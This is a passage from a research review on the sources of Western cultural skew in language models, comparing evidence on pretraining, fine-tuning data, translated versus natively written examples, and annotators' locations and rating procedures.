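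where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gave each group's majority answer. If 70% of the examples give the Democratic answer and the model's agreement score with Democrats is 85%, it has amplified the imbalance by 15 points. A negative score means that the model leans less than its data does. The table averages the published scores over the three models and three pairs of groups, using the mixtures from 10% to 90% and leaving out 50%.

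| Training path | Covered questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| Then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| Then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| Then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| Then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On covered questions, the models amplified the imbalance in 44 of the 45 combinations of path, model and pair of groups. The exception was Qwen on education, after GRPO and then DPO. The amplification persisted when the researchers scored the full probabilities instead of only the top answer, but it largely disappeared when the models reasoned in writing before answering.

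The negative scores on the other questions still show a strong effect. With these mixtures, a model that learned no lean would score −25, so a score of −5 means the models leaned about four-fifths as far as their training data. They had therefore extended a group's views to questions that weren't in the examples. But these questions came from the same American surveys, and a model might not extend what it learned about gun laws to, say, the duties of adult children in Ghana.

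Liu and colleagues conclude that the order of DPO and GRPO matters. The table doesn't fully establish this, because only the last stage used unbalanced data, so reversing the order also changed which method used the unbalanced data.

The base model may matter more on subjects that the fine-tuning examples don't cover, as Ryan and colleagues suggested for rankings of countries. After supervised fine-tuning on a 50/50 mixture, the three models' agreement with evangelical Protestants was 48% to 50% on the religion questions that the examples covered. On the other religion questions, agreement was 63% for Llama, 54% for OLMo and 36% for Qwen. Some of this spread is probably noise, since each set had only 52 questions. The researchers couldn't compare the base models directly because the models chose the first option almost every time before fine-tuning.

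### Removing and passing on a preference

To test how further training can correct a skew, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned eleven versions of Llama whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%, then trained them again on different mixtures of Democratic and Republican answers. After a second round of supervised fine-tuning, every version agreed equally with the two parties at some mixture between 40% and 60% Democratic. DPO on balanced data changed the models little, and correcting a strong lean with DPO required a clear majority of the opposing party's answers.

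By analogy, balanced preference data from Lagos and Los Angeles might not correct a model that has already learned American opinions. The analogy is loose, because the examples in the experiment gave direct and contradictory answers to the same questions. Ordinary fine-tuning data rarely does this, and most of it isn't about opinions.

Training data that expresses no opinions can still pass on those of the model that wrote it. The researchers had models with opposite leans answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary tests, including one of school mathematics, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up their teachers' leans in every combination tested, even when teacher and student came from different model families. Such mathematics examples would appear harmless in counts of cultural content like those by Sahu and colleagues. If the effect extends to values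 that differ between countries, a dataset with almost no cultural content could still pass on the defaults of the model that wrote its answers.

*Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports that fine-tuning directly on cultural data improved cultural alignment in every model tested but also made the models' behaviour less varied. A model's alignment score may therefore rise even as it loses minority views. Supervised fine-tuning similarly reduced the variation among Ziaei's simulated Nigerians and Indonesians.

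### Opinions across languages

English preference data could also affect answers in other languages. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) tested this with 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. They asked 15 models to agree or disagree with the statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, and analysed the six models whose answers stayed reasonably stable when the wording changed. The models' overall positions hardly varied by language, although public opinion differs between the countries where these languages are spoken. One exception was environmental protection, which the models supported more strongly in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

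A model could give similar answers in different languages because it learned the same view separately in each. To test whether opinions pass from one language to another, the researchers used DPO to move two models, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, to the left or right. They trained the models only on English data from party manifestos. The models' positions moved by nearly the same amount in all five languages, with a few small differences in Llama after training towards the right. The shift also appeared when the models wrote summaries instead of choosing an option.

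This is good evidence that fine-tuning in English can change opinions expressed in closely related languages. It doesn't show whether an English preference dataset would have the same effect in Arabic or Amharic, because all five languages are Western and have plenty of text on the web. Weeber and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study by Rochelle Choenni and colleagues, who fine-tuned models in languages such as Farsi and Korean and found that cultural values changed by different amounts in different test languages. Differences in subject, models or languages could explain the disagreement between the two studies.

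### Swapping fine-tuning sets between base models

The experiments so far mostly show how fine-tuning data can affect cultural skew. To compare the effects of the data and the starting model, researchers need a crossed design, in which they fine-tune each starting model on each dataset.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, varied both the starting model and the fine-tuning data to study cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, separately on two instruction datasets, Tülu 2 and Flan. They trained each combination three times with different random seeds and tested for 32 biases. To test for anchoring, they asked the model how much to allocate for a purpose, with and without first asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The bias score was the normalised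 difference between the two answers.

The researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in 32-dimensional space and checked whether models with the same base lay closer together than models with the same fine-tuning data. Sharing a base made two models about 11% closer on average (1.18 apart, versus 1.33 for models with different bases). Sharing fine-tuning data made them about 3% closer (1.24 apart, versus 1.28 for models with different data).

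Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases. The distances show a larger effect for the base model than for the fine-tuning data, but both effects are small compared with the variation that remains within each group. The two base models also differ in size and design as well as in pretraining text, so the effect attributed to pretraining could also reflect those differences. Most of the experiments used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights and could have limited how far fine-tuning changed the models. However, the pattern recurred in fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, which are much more alike in size and design than the other two base models.

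Whether the starting model or the fine-tuning data appears to matter more depends on which alternatives the researchers compare, so this result does not necessarily contradict *Value Drifts*. Itzhak and colleagues paired two very different base models with two instruction sets that nobody designed to teach cognitive biases, which makes the starting model look more important. The fine-tuning data looks more important in *Value Drifts* because Bhatia and colleagues chose sets that turned out to contain very different stances. Cognitive biases are also a poor guide to culture, because a model's tendency to anchor on an irrelevant number is weak evidence of its attitude to divorce.

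### Reward models and their base models

Developers normally build a reward model by training an existing language model to output a score instead of text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the original model's values carry over into those scores. They used ten leading reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, to score possible one-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then ranked the answers by score.

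Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about agency, such as "freedom" and "success". Those built on Gemma favoured words about communion, meaning relationships with others, such as "love" and "friends". The ten highest-scoring words for Gemma's reward models included an average of five about communion and none about agency, while those for Llama's included an average of 3.7 about communion and 2.3 about agency.

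The ten reward models had different training data, so the researchers also trained their own from small Llama and Gemma models, with identical preference data and settings. The gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models was widest at the start of training, and removing most of it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after that much data. The starting Llama and Gemma models had already been fine-tuned, but the researchers found the same difference in the word probabilities of the base models, which supports an origin in pretraining.

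This experiment is more relevant to culture than the one on cognitive biases, because the contrast between agency and communion resembles the one researchers often draw between individualist countries and countries where people are more attached to family or community. But Christian and colleagues ranked single English words and didn't compare any answers with those of a population. Llama and Gemma both come from American companies, so comparing them doesn't compare Western with non-Western training. Qwen's reward models leaned even more towards communion than Gemma's did, which might reflect Chinese text, but one Chinese model family is too little evidence to establish that.

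The result also makes it harder to blame annotators for the skew. Two developers could use the same ratings and get reward models that rank answers differently, because they started from different language models.

### Why the sources may have no fixed shares

It is tempting to ask what percentage of the skew comes from pretraining and what percentage from fine-tuning. An invented example shows why this question may have no single answer. Suppose that two base models, A and B, each go through fine-tuning on set 1 and on set 2, with these skew scores:

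| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base A | 10 | 30 |
| Base B | 14 | 50 |

Moving from base model A with fine-tuning set 1 to base model B with fine-tuning set 2 raises the skew score from 10 to 50. If the base model changes first, the score rises to 14 and then to 50, so the base model accounts for 4 points and the fine-tuning set for 36. If the fine-tuning set changes first, the score rises to 30 and then to 50, so each accounts for 20 points. The base model is responsible for a tenth or half of the rise, depending on the order, and the scores provide no basis for choosing one order over the other.

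The discrepancy comes from an interaction between the two ingredients. Its size is

S(B, 2) − S(A, 2) − S(B, 1) + S(A, 1) = 50 − 30 − 14 + 10 = 16.

If this were zero, both orders would give the same shares. Averaging the two orders assigns 12 points to the base and 28 to the fine-tuning, but neither number is the effect of any change a developer could make. Changing only the base lowers the most skewed model's score by 20 points, and changing only the fine-tuning set lowers it by 36. Making both changes lowers it by only 40, less than the sum of 56.

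The mathematics of RLHF gives a reason to expect interactions. Christian and colleagues set out the standard formula for the model that ideal training would produce:

π(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(β r(x, y)) / Z,

where π_base(y|x) is the starting model's probability of answer y to prompt x, r is the reward, β controls how strongly the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any two answers, the reward multiplies the starting odds by a fixed factor. If that factor is 4 in favour of a Western answer over a local one, a model that began by giving the Western answer 10% of the time will end at 31%, and one that began at 50% will end at 80%. The same reward adds 21 points in one case and 30 in the other. On a scale of log odds the two changes would be equal, so the size of an interaction, and even its existence, can depend on how researchers measure skew.

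Some of the experiments above found this kind of dependence. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced opinions nearly erased the differences between starting models, while DPO on balanced opinions preserved most of them. The estimated effect of the starting model would therefore be close to zero with supervised fine-tuning and large with DPO, even though the models and the balance of opinions were the same.

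## Experiments on translated and natively written fine-tuning data

Developers often translate English fine-tuning examples because writing new ones in each language takes a long time. Volunteers spent about a year writing the Aya Dataset (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024), yet its German training set contains only 241 examples. Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025) machine-translated 10,000 English prompts into each of 12 languages, including German, for a single experiment in *The Art of Asking*. Even the Aya project used translation for many components of its separate Aya Collection, as Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) note in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*.

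### What a translation carries

Translation changes an example's language but usually keeps its cultural setting. Suppose an English prompt asks for an email to "my boss, Karen", requesting the Friday after Thanksgiving off. The example answer greets Karen, makes the request in the first line and then mentions a drive to see family in Ohio. A flawless Korean translation can still describe an American employee. The holiday is still Thanksgiving, not Chuseok, the Korean harvest festival, and the writer still uses a manager's first name, where a Korean employee would normally use a title. English "you" doesn't mark the level of politeness, so the translator has to guess which Korean verb endings fit. The request also still comes before the reason, even if a Korean employee would prefer a different order.

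A single word in a prompt can affect the whole answer. In Mora and colleagues' illustration, the model lists American dishes when a German prompt keeps the English word "Thanksgiving". When the prompt uses "Erntedankfest", the German harvest festival, instead, the model lists bread, fruit, pumpkin and potato dishes.

However, hiring native speakers does not guarantee local content. For *CARE* (2025), Guo, Naous and colleagues reviewed the Aya Dataset by hand and judged 27% of the Chinese examples, 18% of the Japanese and 3% of the Arabic to be culturally relevant. Many of the others were general questions, such as how many hearts an octopus has. These shares are far below the 68% that Sahu and colleagues found across all languages using a model, probably in part because the model's labels were broader.

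The term "native data" combines the language of the examples, the background of their authors and the subject matter. If a model improves after training on native data, any of the three could be responsible.

### Matched sets in Spanish, Russian and Chinese

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned eight base models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen 1.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on one language at a time. Their native sets were Aya's 3,854 Spanish, 423 Russian and 3,944 Chinese examples. For each language, they drew the same number of examples from Aya's English part and translated them, once with Google Translate and once with Cohere's Command R model, so the translated sets differ in content from the native ones.

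The table averages the published scores for the four largest models from the three families (Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B and 14B). The last column also averages over the two translators.

| Test | Origin of the questions | Native examples | Translated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMMLU, knowledge including Chinese culture | Chinese | 58.0 | 55.5 |
| TyDi QA, questions about articles | Russian | 33.3 | 30.7 |
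| XQuAD, finding an answer in a passage | English, human translation | 29.8 | 21.6 |
| MGSM, school mathematics | English, human translation | 33.9 | 33.5 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | English, machine translation | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| Open questions, GPT-4-Turbo's rating out of 5 | English, human translation | 3.9 | 2.8 |

Native examples had a modest advantage on the Chinese and Russian tests and almost none on mathematics and MMLU. The largest advantages were on XQuAD and the open questions, where knowledge of China or Russia should help least because the questions were translated from English. When Chen and colleagues used open questions originally asked in the three languages, native examples gave no advantage. With Command R+ as the judge, native examples gave a slight advantage only to larger models answering translated questions.

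Local knowledge probably doesn't explain the XQuAD gap. Chen and colleagues translated each prompt and its answer separately, so an answer copied from a passage may no longer match the translated passage. Such mismatches could teach a model to paraphrase when it should copy.

The gap also depends on the training settings. With a learning rate a hundred times lower, the average XQuAD scores were 25.1 for native examples and 24.7 for translated ones. The gap may have shrunk because the models learned less from both sets, but both Qwen models scored over 6 points higher with translated examples than they had at the original rate. Chen and colleagues conclude that lowering the learning rate does not close the gap on tasks where the model has to generate text, but these figures contradict that.

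To separate the effects of bad translation from those of missing local content, the researchers translated the native Chinese and Russian examples into English and back again. This round trip damages the wording but keeps the original subject matter. On CMMLU, models fine-tuned on the round-trip examples scored higher than those fine-tuned on examples translated from English in all ten combinations of model and translator. On the Russian test, they scored higher in only six of ten.

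The CMMLU scores give a rough estimate of how much of the native advantage comes from the content's origin rather than from avoiding translation damage. On average, the four models in the table scored 1.1 points higher when fine-tuned with native examples than with round-trip ones, and 1.4 points higher with round-trip examples than with those translated from English. Round-trip examples are translated twice, which probably does more damage than translating once, so on these averages the content's origin accounts for at least 1.4 of the 2.5 points. But CMMLU tests knowledge, and none of these tests measures a model's values.

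### How translated tests hide the difference

A test translated from English measures only the knowledge that the English version measures. If a model learns about Chinese funerals from natively written examples, its score on MMLU in Chinese will probably not reflect the improvement. Better translation doesn't solve this. Chen and colleagues compared machine-translated MMLU with a professional human translation, and no model's scores on the two differed by more than 1.2 points.

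Translated tests may also favour translated training data because both contain the same unnatural phrasing. A developer who trains and tests on translations could conclude that native examples are not worth their cost, even though the test was unlikely to show their value.

*Gold vs. Translation* (2026) reports that the developers of MultiLoKo, a test in 31 languages, found score gaps of more than 20 percentage points between locally sourced and translated questions for some combinations of model and language. The same review reports that model rankings on Global MMLU change when researchers count only the culturally sensitive questions.

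### Rewriting translated prompts

Mora and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of translation by starting every version of their data from translated prompts. They left the prompts unchanged in one version, used Google's Gemma 3 27B to make the wording more natural in a second, and had it also adapt the cultural setting in a third. They then used Gemma to answer all the prompts and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model on each version, along with the same kinds of standard fine-tuning data.

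Natural wording hardly changed accuracy on knowledge tests, which went from 52.5% to 53.1% on Global MMLU and from 47.0% to 46.9% on INCLUDE, which uses local exam questions. Cultural adaptation raised accuracy to 57.9% on Global MMLU and 50.8% on INCLUDE. Natural wording helped with open-ended writing, where a GPT-4.1 judge preferred the resulting answers to those of the translation-only model 63.8% of the time.

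The third version's gains must come partly from something other than its cultural content. Accuracy on school mathematics also rose, from 56.5% with natural wording to 66.0% with cultural adaptation, and replacing Thanksgiving with Christmas should not improve a model's arithmetic. The adapted prompts were also, for example, longer and contained more predictable text. The second version changed more than wording too, since replacing "Thanksgiving" with "Erntedankfest" changes the festival.

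All 12 languages are spoken in Europe, so moving an example from an American setting to a German one keeps it within the West. The same American company's model also wrote every answer and could have passed on its own cultural defaults, whatever the prompt's setting.

### The same content in different languages

Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, tested whether the language of a training text affects a model's values independently of its content. They trained mT5, Google's multilingual model, on the same passages from Wikipedia, the Bible and the Quran, translated into Farsi, Hindi, Korean and Russian. They used mT5's pretraining task of filling in missing words, so the experiment is only an indirect guide to fine-tuning on prompts and answers.

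They then tested the model in 13 languages with 237 statements adapted from the World Values Survey. In one, the model must choose whether it is "important" or "unimportant" to do interesting work. For each language, the model's probabilities for the first option in each statement form a list of 237 numbers, which the researchers call a cultural profile. They measured alignment as the rank correlation between a profile and a country's survey answers.

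Training the smallest mT5 on 2,000 sentences changed between 7% and 43% of its answers, depending on the text, the training language and the test language. The training language had little effect on which answers changed. On average, only 14% of the changes occurred with just one of the four languages. Choenni and colleagues suggest that the model was less confident about some answers before this training. If it gave its two options nearly equal probability, almost any further training could reverse the choice.

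The direction of change varied more. The researchers write that training mostly improved alignment with human survey answers, but it did not reliably bring a language's profile closer to that of its own country. The table shows the change in correlation, averaged over the training languages, for the four test languages whose home countries the researchers used in this comparison.

| Test language and country | After the Bible | After the Quran |
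|---|---|---|
| German, Germany | +0.11 | +0.18 |
| Urdu, Pakistan | −0.11 | −0.08 |
| Serbian, Serbia | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| Vietnamese, Vietnam | −0.14 | −0.15 |

The Vietnamese profile moved towards German survey answers instead, by 0.15 and 0.19, although none of this training text was in German or English. A move towards a Western country's answers is therefore weak evidence that the training text contained Western values. All the correlations stayed low, so even fairly large changes left the model a poor match for any population.

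Choenni and colleagues also estimated which 100 training sentences had most influenced each changed answer. When two training languages produced the same change, fewer than 5% of the influential sentences were translations of each other. To Choenni and colleagues, this suggests that the meaning of the text may not be the main cause of the changes. The result is a reason to be cautious about attributing a small model's shifts to the values expressed in its training data.

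*From Surveys to Narratives* also compares English with translated training data, in this case survey answers about values. The researchers trained separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B on answers from ten cultural settings, once in English and once in translation. But they compared the two languages only on MMLU, which tests factual knowledge. The base model averaged 33.6 with either language, and the chat model averaged 42.8 with English and 41.6 with translations. All four averages were below the models' scores before this training (35.1 and 45.4). The gap between languages was large in some individual cases, such as the base model's Portuguese version, which scored 46.4 with English data and 28.8 with translated data. Without repeated runs, it is unclear how much of that gap is noise.

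The researchers separately tested whether training the chat model on survey answers helped it recognise what people in each setting find offensive. The version trained on a setting's own answers did best for only two of the ten settings, Chinese and Spanish. The Spanish version, trained on answers from Argentina and Mexico, did best for eight, including Arabic and Bengali. On average, a setting's own version scored 76% as high as the best version. Adding short stories about local etiquette raised this to 89%, so the kind of cultural material may matter as well as its origin.

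### Local and foreign subject matter

Guo and colleagues tested subject matter more directly, using preference tuning. They collected questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture in each culture's language, and native speakers scored nine models' answers to each question. The researchers paired the best and worst answers to each question for DPO. After tuning, GPT-4o graded each model's answers to 150 new questions per culture on a scale of 1 to 10, using human answers as a reference.

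The researchers also tuned the same models on general-purpose preference data. The table averages the published scores for Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

| Preference data | Origin | Subject matter | Chinese culture | Arab culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.27 | 3.84 |
| OpenOrca | Translated from English | General | 5.11 | 3.99 |
| UltraFeedback | Translated from English | General | 5.35 | 4.18 |
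| HelpSteer3 | Native | General | 5.03 | not tested |
| CARE | Mostly native | Cultural | 5.75 | 4.29 |

Natively written data on general subjects did not help the models with Chinese culture. Fine-tuning on one such dataset, HelpSteer3, lowered the scores of three of the four models, whereas fine-tuning on CARE, which focuses on culture, raised all four. This suggests that the subject of the data mattered more than whether it was natively written, though the datasets also differ in their raters and the quality of their answers.

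Translated data was a better substitute in Arabic. UltraFeedback produced about three-quarters of CARE's improvement, though it had roughly three times as many Arabic examples. CARE had an advantage in this comparison because its training and test questions came from the same collection. It also improved results on most outside tests of cultural knowledge, but not on the Arabic part of INCLUDE.

In a more controlled experiment, Guo and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 8B on pairs about the local culture, pairs about foreign cultures, or an even mix of the two, keeping the total number of pairs the same. They used 675 pairs in Chinese and 547 in Arabic. They report that foreign pairs alone lowered scores on the local culture and that the mix did best. They also report that adding native pairs raised scores from 4.69 to 4.87 for Chinese and from 2.98 to 3.50 for Arabic, but the paper's introduction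 attributes the same increases to mixing local and foreign pairs, so it is unclear which conditions these figures compare.

The starting scores make the result harder to interpret. Before tuning, the model had scored 3.78 on Chinese culture and 3.30 on Arab culture in the main test. If 4.69 and 2.98 are the scores after training on foreign pairs alone, that training raised the Chinese score by nearly a point and lowered the Arab score. Most of the Chinese gain would then have come from something other than Chinese subject matter, such as learning the answer style that raters liked. The further increase of 0.18 is small for a test of 150 questions and could easily be due to chance.

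CARE measures what a model knows about a culture and how well it explains that culture, not whether the model shares the culture's values. Its opinion questions include whether Chinese people like stinky tofu, and the researchers left out highly controversial subjects.

### Language, author and subject matter

The five most controlled comparisons vary different parts of native data.

| Comparison | What differed | What stayed the same | What the researchers measured |
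|---|---|---|---|
| Choenni and colleagues, translations of the same text | Language | Subject matter and original authors | Answers to value statements |
| *From Surveys to Narratives*, English or translated data | Language | Survey questions and answers | General knowledge |
| Chen and colleagues, round-trip or English-origin examples | Authors and subject matter | Language and use of machine translation | Knowledge and reading |
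| Mora and colleagues, natural wording with or without cultural adaptation | Mainly subject matter | Language and the model writing the answers | Knowledge, mathematics and writing |
| Guo and colleagues, local or foreign pairs | Subject matter | Language and pool of raters | Knowledge of local culture |

Subject matter is the best-supported cause of differences in cultural knowledge, although each of the three experiments behind it has a complication. The evidence on values is much more limited, since it comes from one small model trained on religious and encyclopaedic text and addresses only language as a possible cause.

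None of the five comparisons isolates the effect of the author's background. Researchers could do so by asking people in Accra and Boston to answer the same English prompts, such as how to settle a quarrel between brothers or whether to lend money to a friend. With language and subject held constant, two models fine-tuned on the two sets of answers would differ only because of what the authors wrote. Comparing both models' answers with Ghanaian and American survey answers would then show whether the authors' values had carried over to the models.

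## Evidence on annotators and their location

Annotators are an attractive explanation for Western skew because developers can change who rates a model's answers much more easily than they can change the web. Annotators' location contributes to the skew only if four things are true. The annotators must come mainly from Western countries. People from different countries must rate the same answers differently. Training, through a reward model or a direct method such as DPO, must capture that difference, and the tuned model's answers must reflect it.

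### Where annotators live

Many annotators live outside the West. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reported that many of the people who labelled its data came from Southeast and South Asia. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail about an open dataset of 40,476 comparisons from the chip company Nvidia. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part, but the mix of countries differed sharply between the dataset's four parts. In the table, the English-speaking countries are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.

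| Part | Comparisons | Annotators in the US | In the five English-speaking countries | Largest groups elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 57% | 89% | Philippines 3.2%, India 2.8%, Mexico 2.8% |
| Science and technology | 4,918 | 59% | 90% | Mexico 3.1%, India 2.5%, Philippines 2.1% |
| Code | 8,857 | 25% | 36% | India 19.9%, Egypt 15.4%, Palestinian territories 4.7% |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 6% | 14% | China 12.9%, South Korea 7.1%, Taiwan 6.0% |

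Indian and Egyptian annotators mostly judged code, where their views on family or religion hardly matter. English requests for advice or opinions would mostly fall in the general part, where about nine in ten annotators lived in the five English-speaking countries. The multilingual part covers 13 languages, eight of them European, and leaves out Arabic, Hindi and every African language.

These figures count annotators rather than ratings, and a few people can produce most of a dataset. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that 28 of the 115 annotators for Anthropic's HH-RLHF data supplied most of the ratings.

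### Instructions and screening

Hiring annotators outside the West doesn't guarantee non-Western ratings, because annotators follow written instructions. Wang and colleagues' annotators scored each answer on five scales, chose the better of two answers, justified the choice, and could check facts online. An annotator in Manila who follows such instructions judges how well an answer serves the person who asked, so she may favor advice she wouldn't give her own brother. The prompts came from collections of real conversations with chatbots, so annotators could express a view on family duty only if a user had raised the subject.

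Screening ratings for agreement can also remove cultural differences. Three to five people rated each comparison from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The developers kept the three ratings closest to one another and discarded the comparison if those three still differed by more than two points.

Suppose five annotators compare two replies to a woman who wants to move abroad but has elderly parents at home. Three prefer the reply that encourages her to go, with ratings of 2, 2 and 1. The other two prefer the reply that asks her to stay, and both give −2. The procedure keeps the first three ratings, averages them to 1.67 and records a 2, so the other two ratings have no effect. If there were four annotators and two gave 2 while two gave −2, the procedure would discard the comparison, because any three ratings would include both values.

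Wang and colleagues treat large disagreements as a sign that a task is too subjective or that annotators missed something. Screening on this basis makes sense for a coding question, but it could remove the comparisons on which cultures differ most. Annotators agreed very closely in the final dataset (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The researchers credit this partly to the screening, so the high kappa is weak evidence that people in different countries agree.

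### Ratings without instructions

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through an online platform for paid tasks. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. They wrote their own prompts, often about their values or a controversial topic, and rated up to four models' first answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave them no definition of a good answer.

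The researchers ranked the models by how often each beat the others. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than it did overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower among those from Asia, and Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among those in the United States. Some of these shifts may be noise, because the order of the top ten models varied by chance among random groups of 100 participants. Participants in different regions also asked about different things, with Americans asking about abortion more often than people from any other region.

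A preference for one model over another is also weak evidence about values. Refusals received lower scores and longer answers received higher ones, although the features that Kirk and colleagues measured explained only 6% of the variation. However, PRISM may understate the differences between countries because its participants were disproportionately White, Western and educated. For example, a Mexican who does paid online tasks in English may have more in common with American participants than most Mexicans do.

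Zhang and colleagues, who work mainly at Meta, had people in five countries choose from the same set of answers. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips or for help talking to a mother, and chose one of four answers in a local language. For most prompts, three of the answers represented the two ends and the middle of one axis of Inglehart and Welzel's cultural map. The fourth was the ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

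Preferences varied widely within each country but hardly differed between countries. The researchers think this may be because the everyday prompts were much less political than the survey questions behind the map. People who disagree about a political issue such as abortion may well prefer the same advice on productivity.

However, the main analysis leaves out every case in which a participant chose Llama's ordinary answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, compared with 25% for random choices. The researchers generally classed these answers as secular or self-expressive, so leaving them out removed more choices of that kind from the American results than from the Indian ones, which could hide a difference in values. Americans may also simply have preferred the wording, since Llama generated all four answers in English and professional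 translators translated them for the other countries.

Groups of annotators may still differ when they try to judge on someone else's behalf. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) asked annotators how fairly a content moderator would be treating pairs of sentences. Their judgements varied with age, politics, education and LGBTQ+ identity, both when they gave their own opinions and when they estimated the average American's. Models trained on different groups' judgements differed in accuracy on the same test. The study did not compare countries.

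### The answers on offer

Annotators can teach a model only preferences between the answers they see. Suppose a grieving person would like a reply that mentions their faith. If all four candidate replies are secular, an annotator cannot express that preference by choosing among them. Zhang and colleagues had 21 models answer everyday prompts in English, and nearly all leaned secular and self-expressive. When a model produced four answers to a prompt, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average, and one that emphasised survival values 30% of the time.

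The researchers then tested how much this limits preference tuning. They used PRISM's prompts and had GPT-4o act as an annotator with fixed values, such as one who always chooses the more traditional answer. They trained two Llama models on these choices with several methods, including DPO, and had the same simulated annotator compare the tuned models with the originals.

When Llama generated the candidate answers independently, the fine-tuned models showed the desired value more strongly than the original models only about half the time, no better than chance. Using PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, did not solve the problem. But when the researchers prompted Llama to write four answers together, with diverse values represented among them, the fine-tuned models showed the desired value more strongly in about 70% to 90% of comparisons.

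The annotator's values were the same in each case, so the failed runs must have failed because the answers were too similar. Developers could therefore replace American annotators with Indian ones who hold quite different values and see little change in the model. This fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that standard preference data mostly does not change a model's stances. The successful runs are evidence that ratings can change a model's values when the answers differ enough. Human annotators would probably have a smaller effect, because people from one country disagree with one another far more than GPT-4o's repeated judgements do.

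### Reward models for seven countries

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models can learn the preferences of a particular country. The researchers started with two existing reward models, a small one from the OpenAssistant project and a newer one with 8 billion parameters from Tülu 3. For each of seven countries, they trained a copy of both models on that country's PRISM ratings, holding back 15% of its participants for testing. The table shows the percentage of test comparisons in which the reward model gave the higher score to the answer the participant preferred. Guessing would score 50%.

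| Country | OpenAssistant, before | OpenAssistant, after | Tülu 3, before | Tülu 3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.5 | 60.0 | 63.6 | 63.6 |
| South Africa | 64.1 | 61.8 | 63.4 | 61.5 |
| New Zealand | 56.6 | 62.6 | 61.6 | 65.7 |
| Australia | 59.6 | 59.9 | 66.2 | 65.0 |
| Mexico | 51.6 | 60.9 | 51.6 | 52.2 |
| Israel | 63.0 | 66.0 | 62.7 | 62.5 |
| Canada | 60.4 | 63.6 | 68.8 | 69.6 |
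| Average | 58.6 | 62.1 | 62.6 | 62.9 |

Training on a country's ratings raised the older model's average accuracy by 3.6 points but the newer one's by only 0.3. The newer model was slightly more accurate before this training than the older one was after it. Much of what the older model learned may therefore have been general, such as what PRISM participants everywhere liked in a short answer. Testing the Chilean reward model on Canadian ratings would help settle this, but the main results cover only tests of each model on its own country's ratings.

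The pattern across countries doesn't match their cultural distance from the United States either. New Zealand had the largest gain with Tülu 3, while both models got worse at predicting South African preferences. The test groups were also small. Oh and colleagues included countries with more than 20 participants, and a country with 25 would have had about four in its test group.

The researchers also developed a training method that gives less weight to ratings that conflict with the original reward model. The weight of a comparison is

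W = min(e^((r₊ − r₋)/β), 1),

where r₊ and r₋ are the original model's scores for the answers that the participant preferred and rejected, and β is a constant. With β = 1, a comparison in which the rejected answer originally scored one point higher gets a weight of 0.37. If it scored three points higher, the weight is 0.05. The reasoning is that a strong conflict is more likely to be a mistake or an extreme view. But the method could also suppress the largest genuine differences between cultures. Combined with a filter that keeps mostly the conflicting comparisons, it raised the older model's average accuracy to 63.4%.

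On GlobalOpinionQA, this method raised the older model's similarity to public opinion in Chile, Mexico and Canada from about 83 to 92 out of 100 for each, but slightly lowered it for Australia. The gains were so alike across the three countries that they may have come partly from less extreme scores, which can raise a model's similarity to any divided population.

### Llama 2 and Nigerian English

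Evidence that annotators affect the finished model comes mainly from a natural experiment. In March 2024, the data company Scale AI cut off access to its annotation platform, Remotasks, in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan. *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi, 2026) compared Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, with Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. If Nigerian annotators had worked on Llama 2 but not on Llama 3.1, only Llama 2 should have picked up Nigerian English during post-training.

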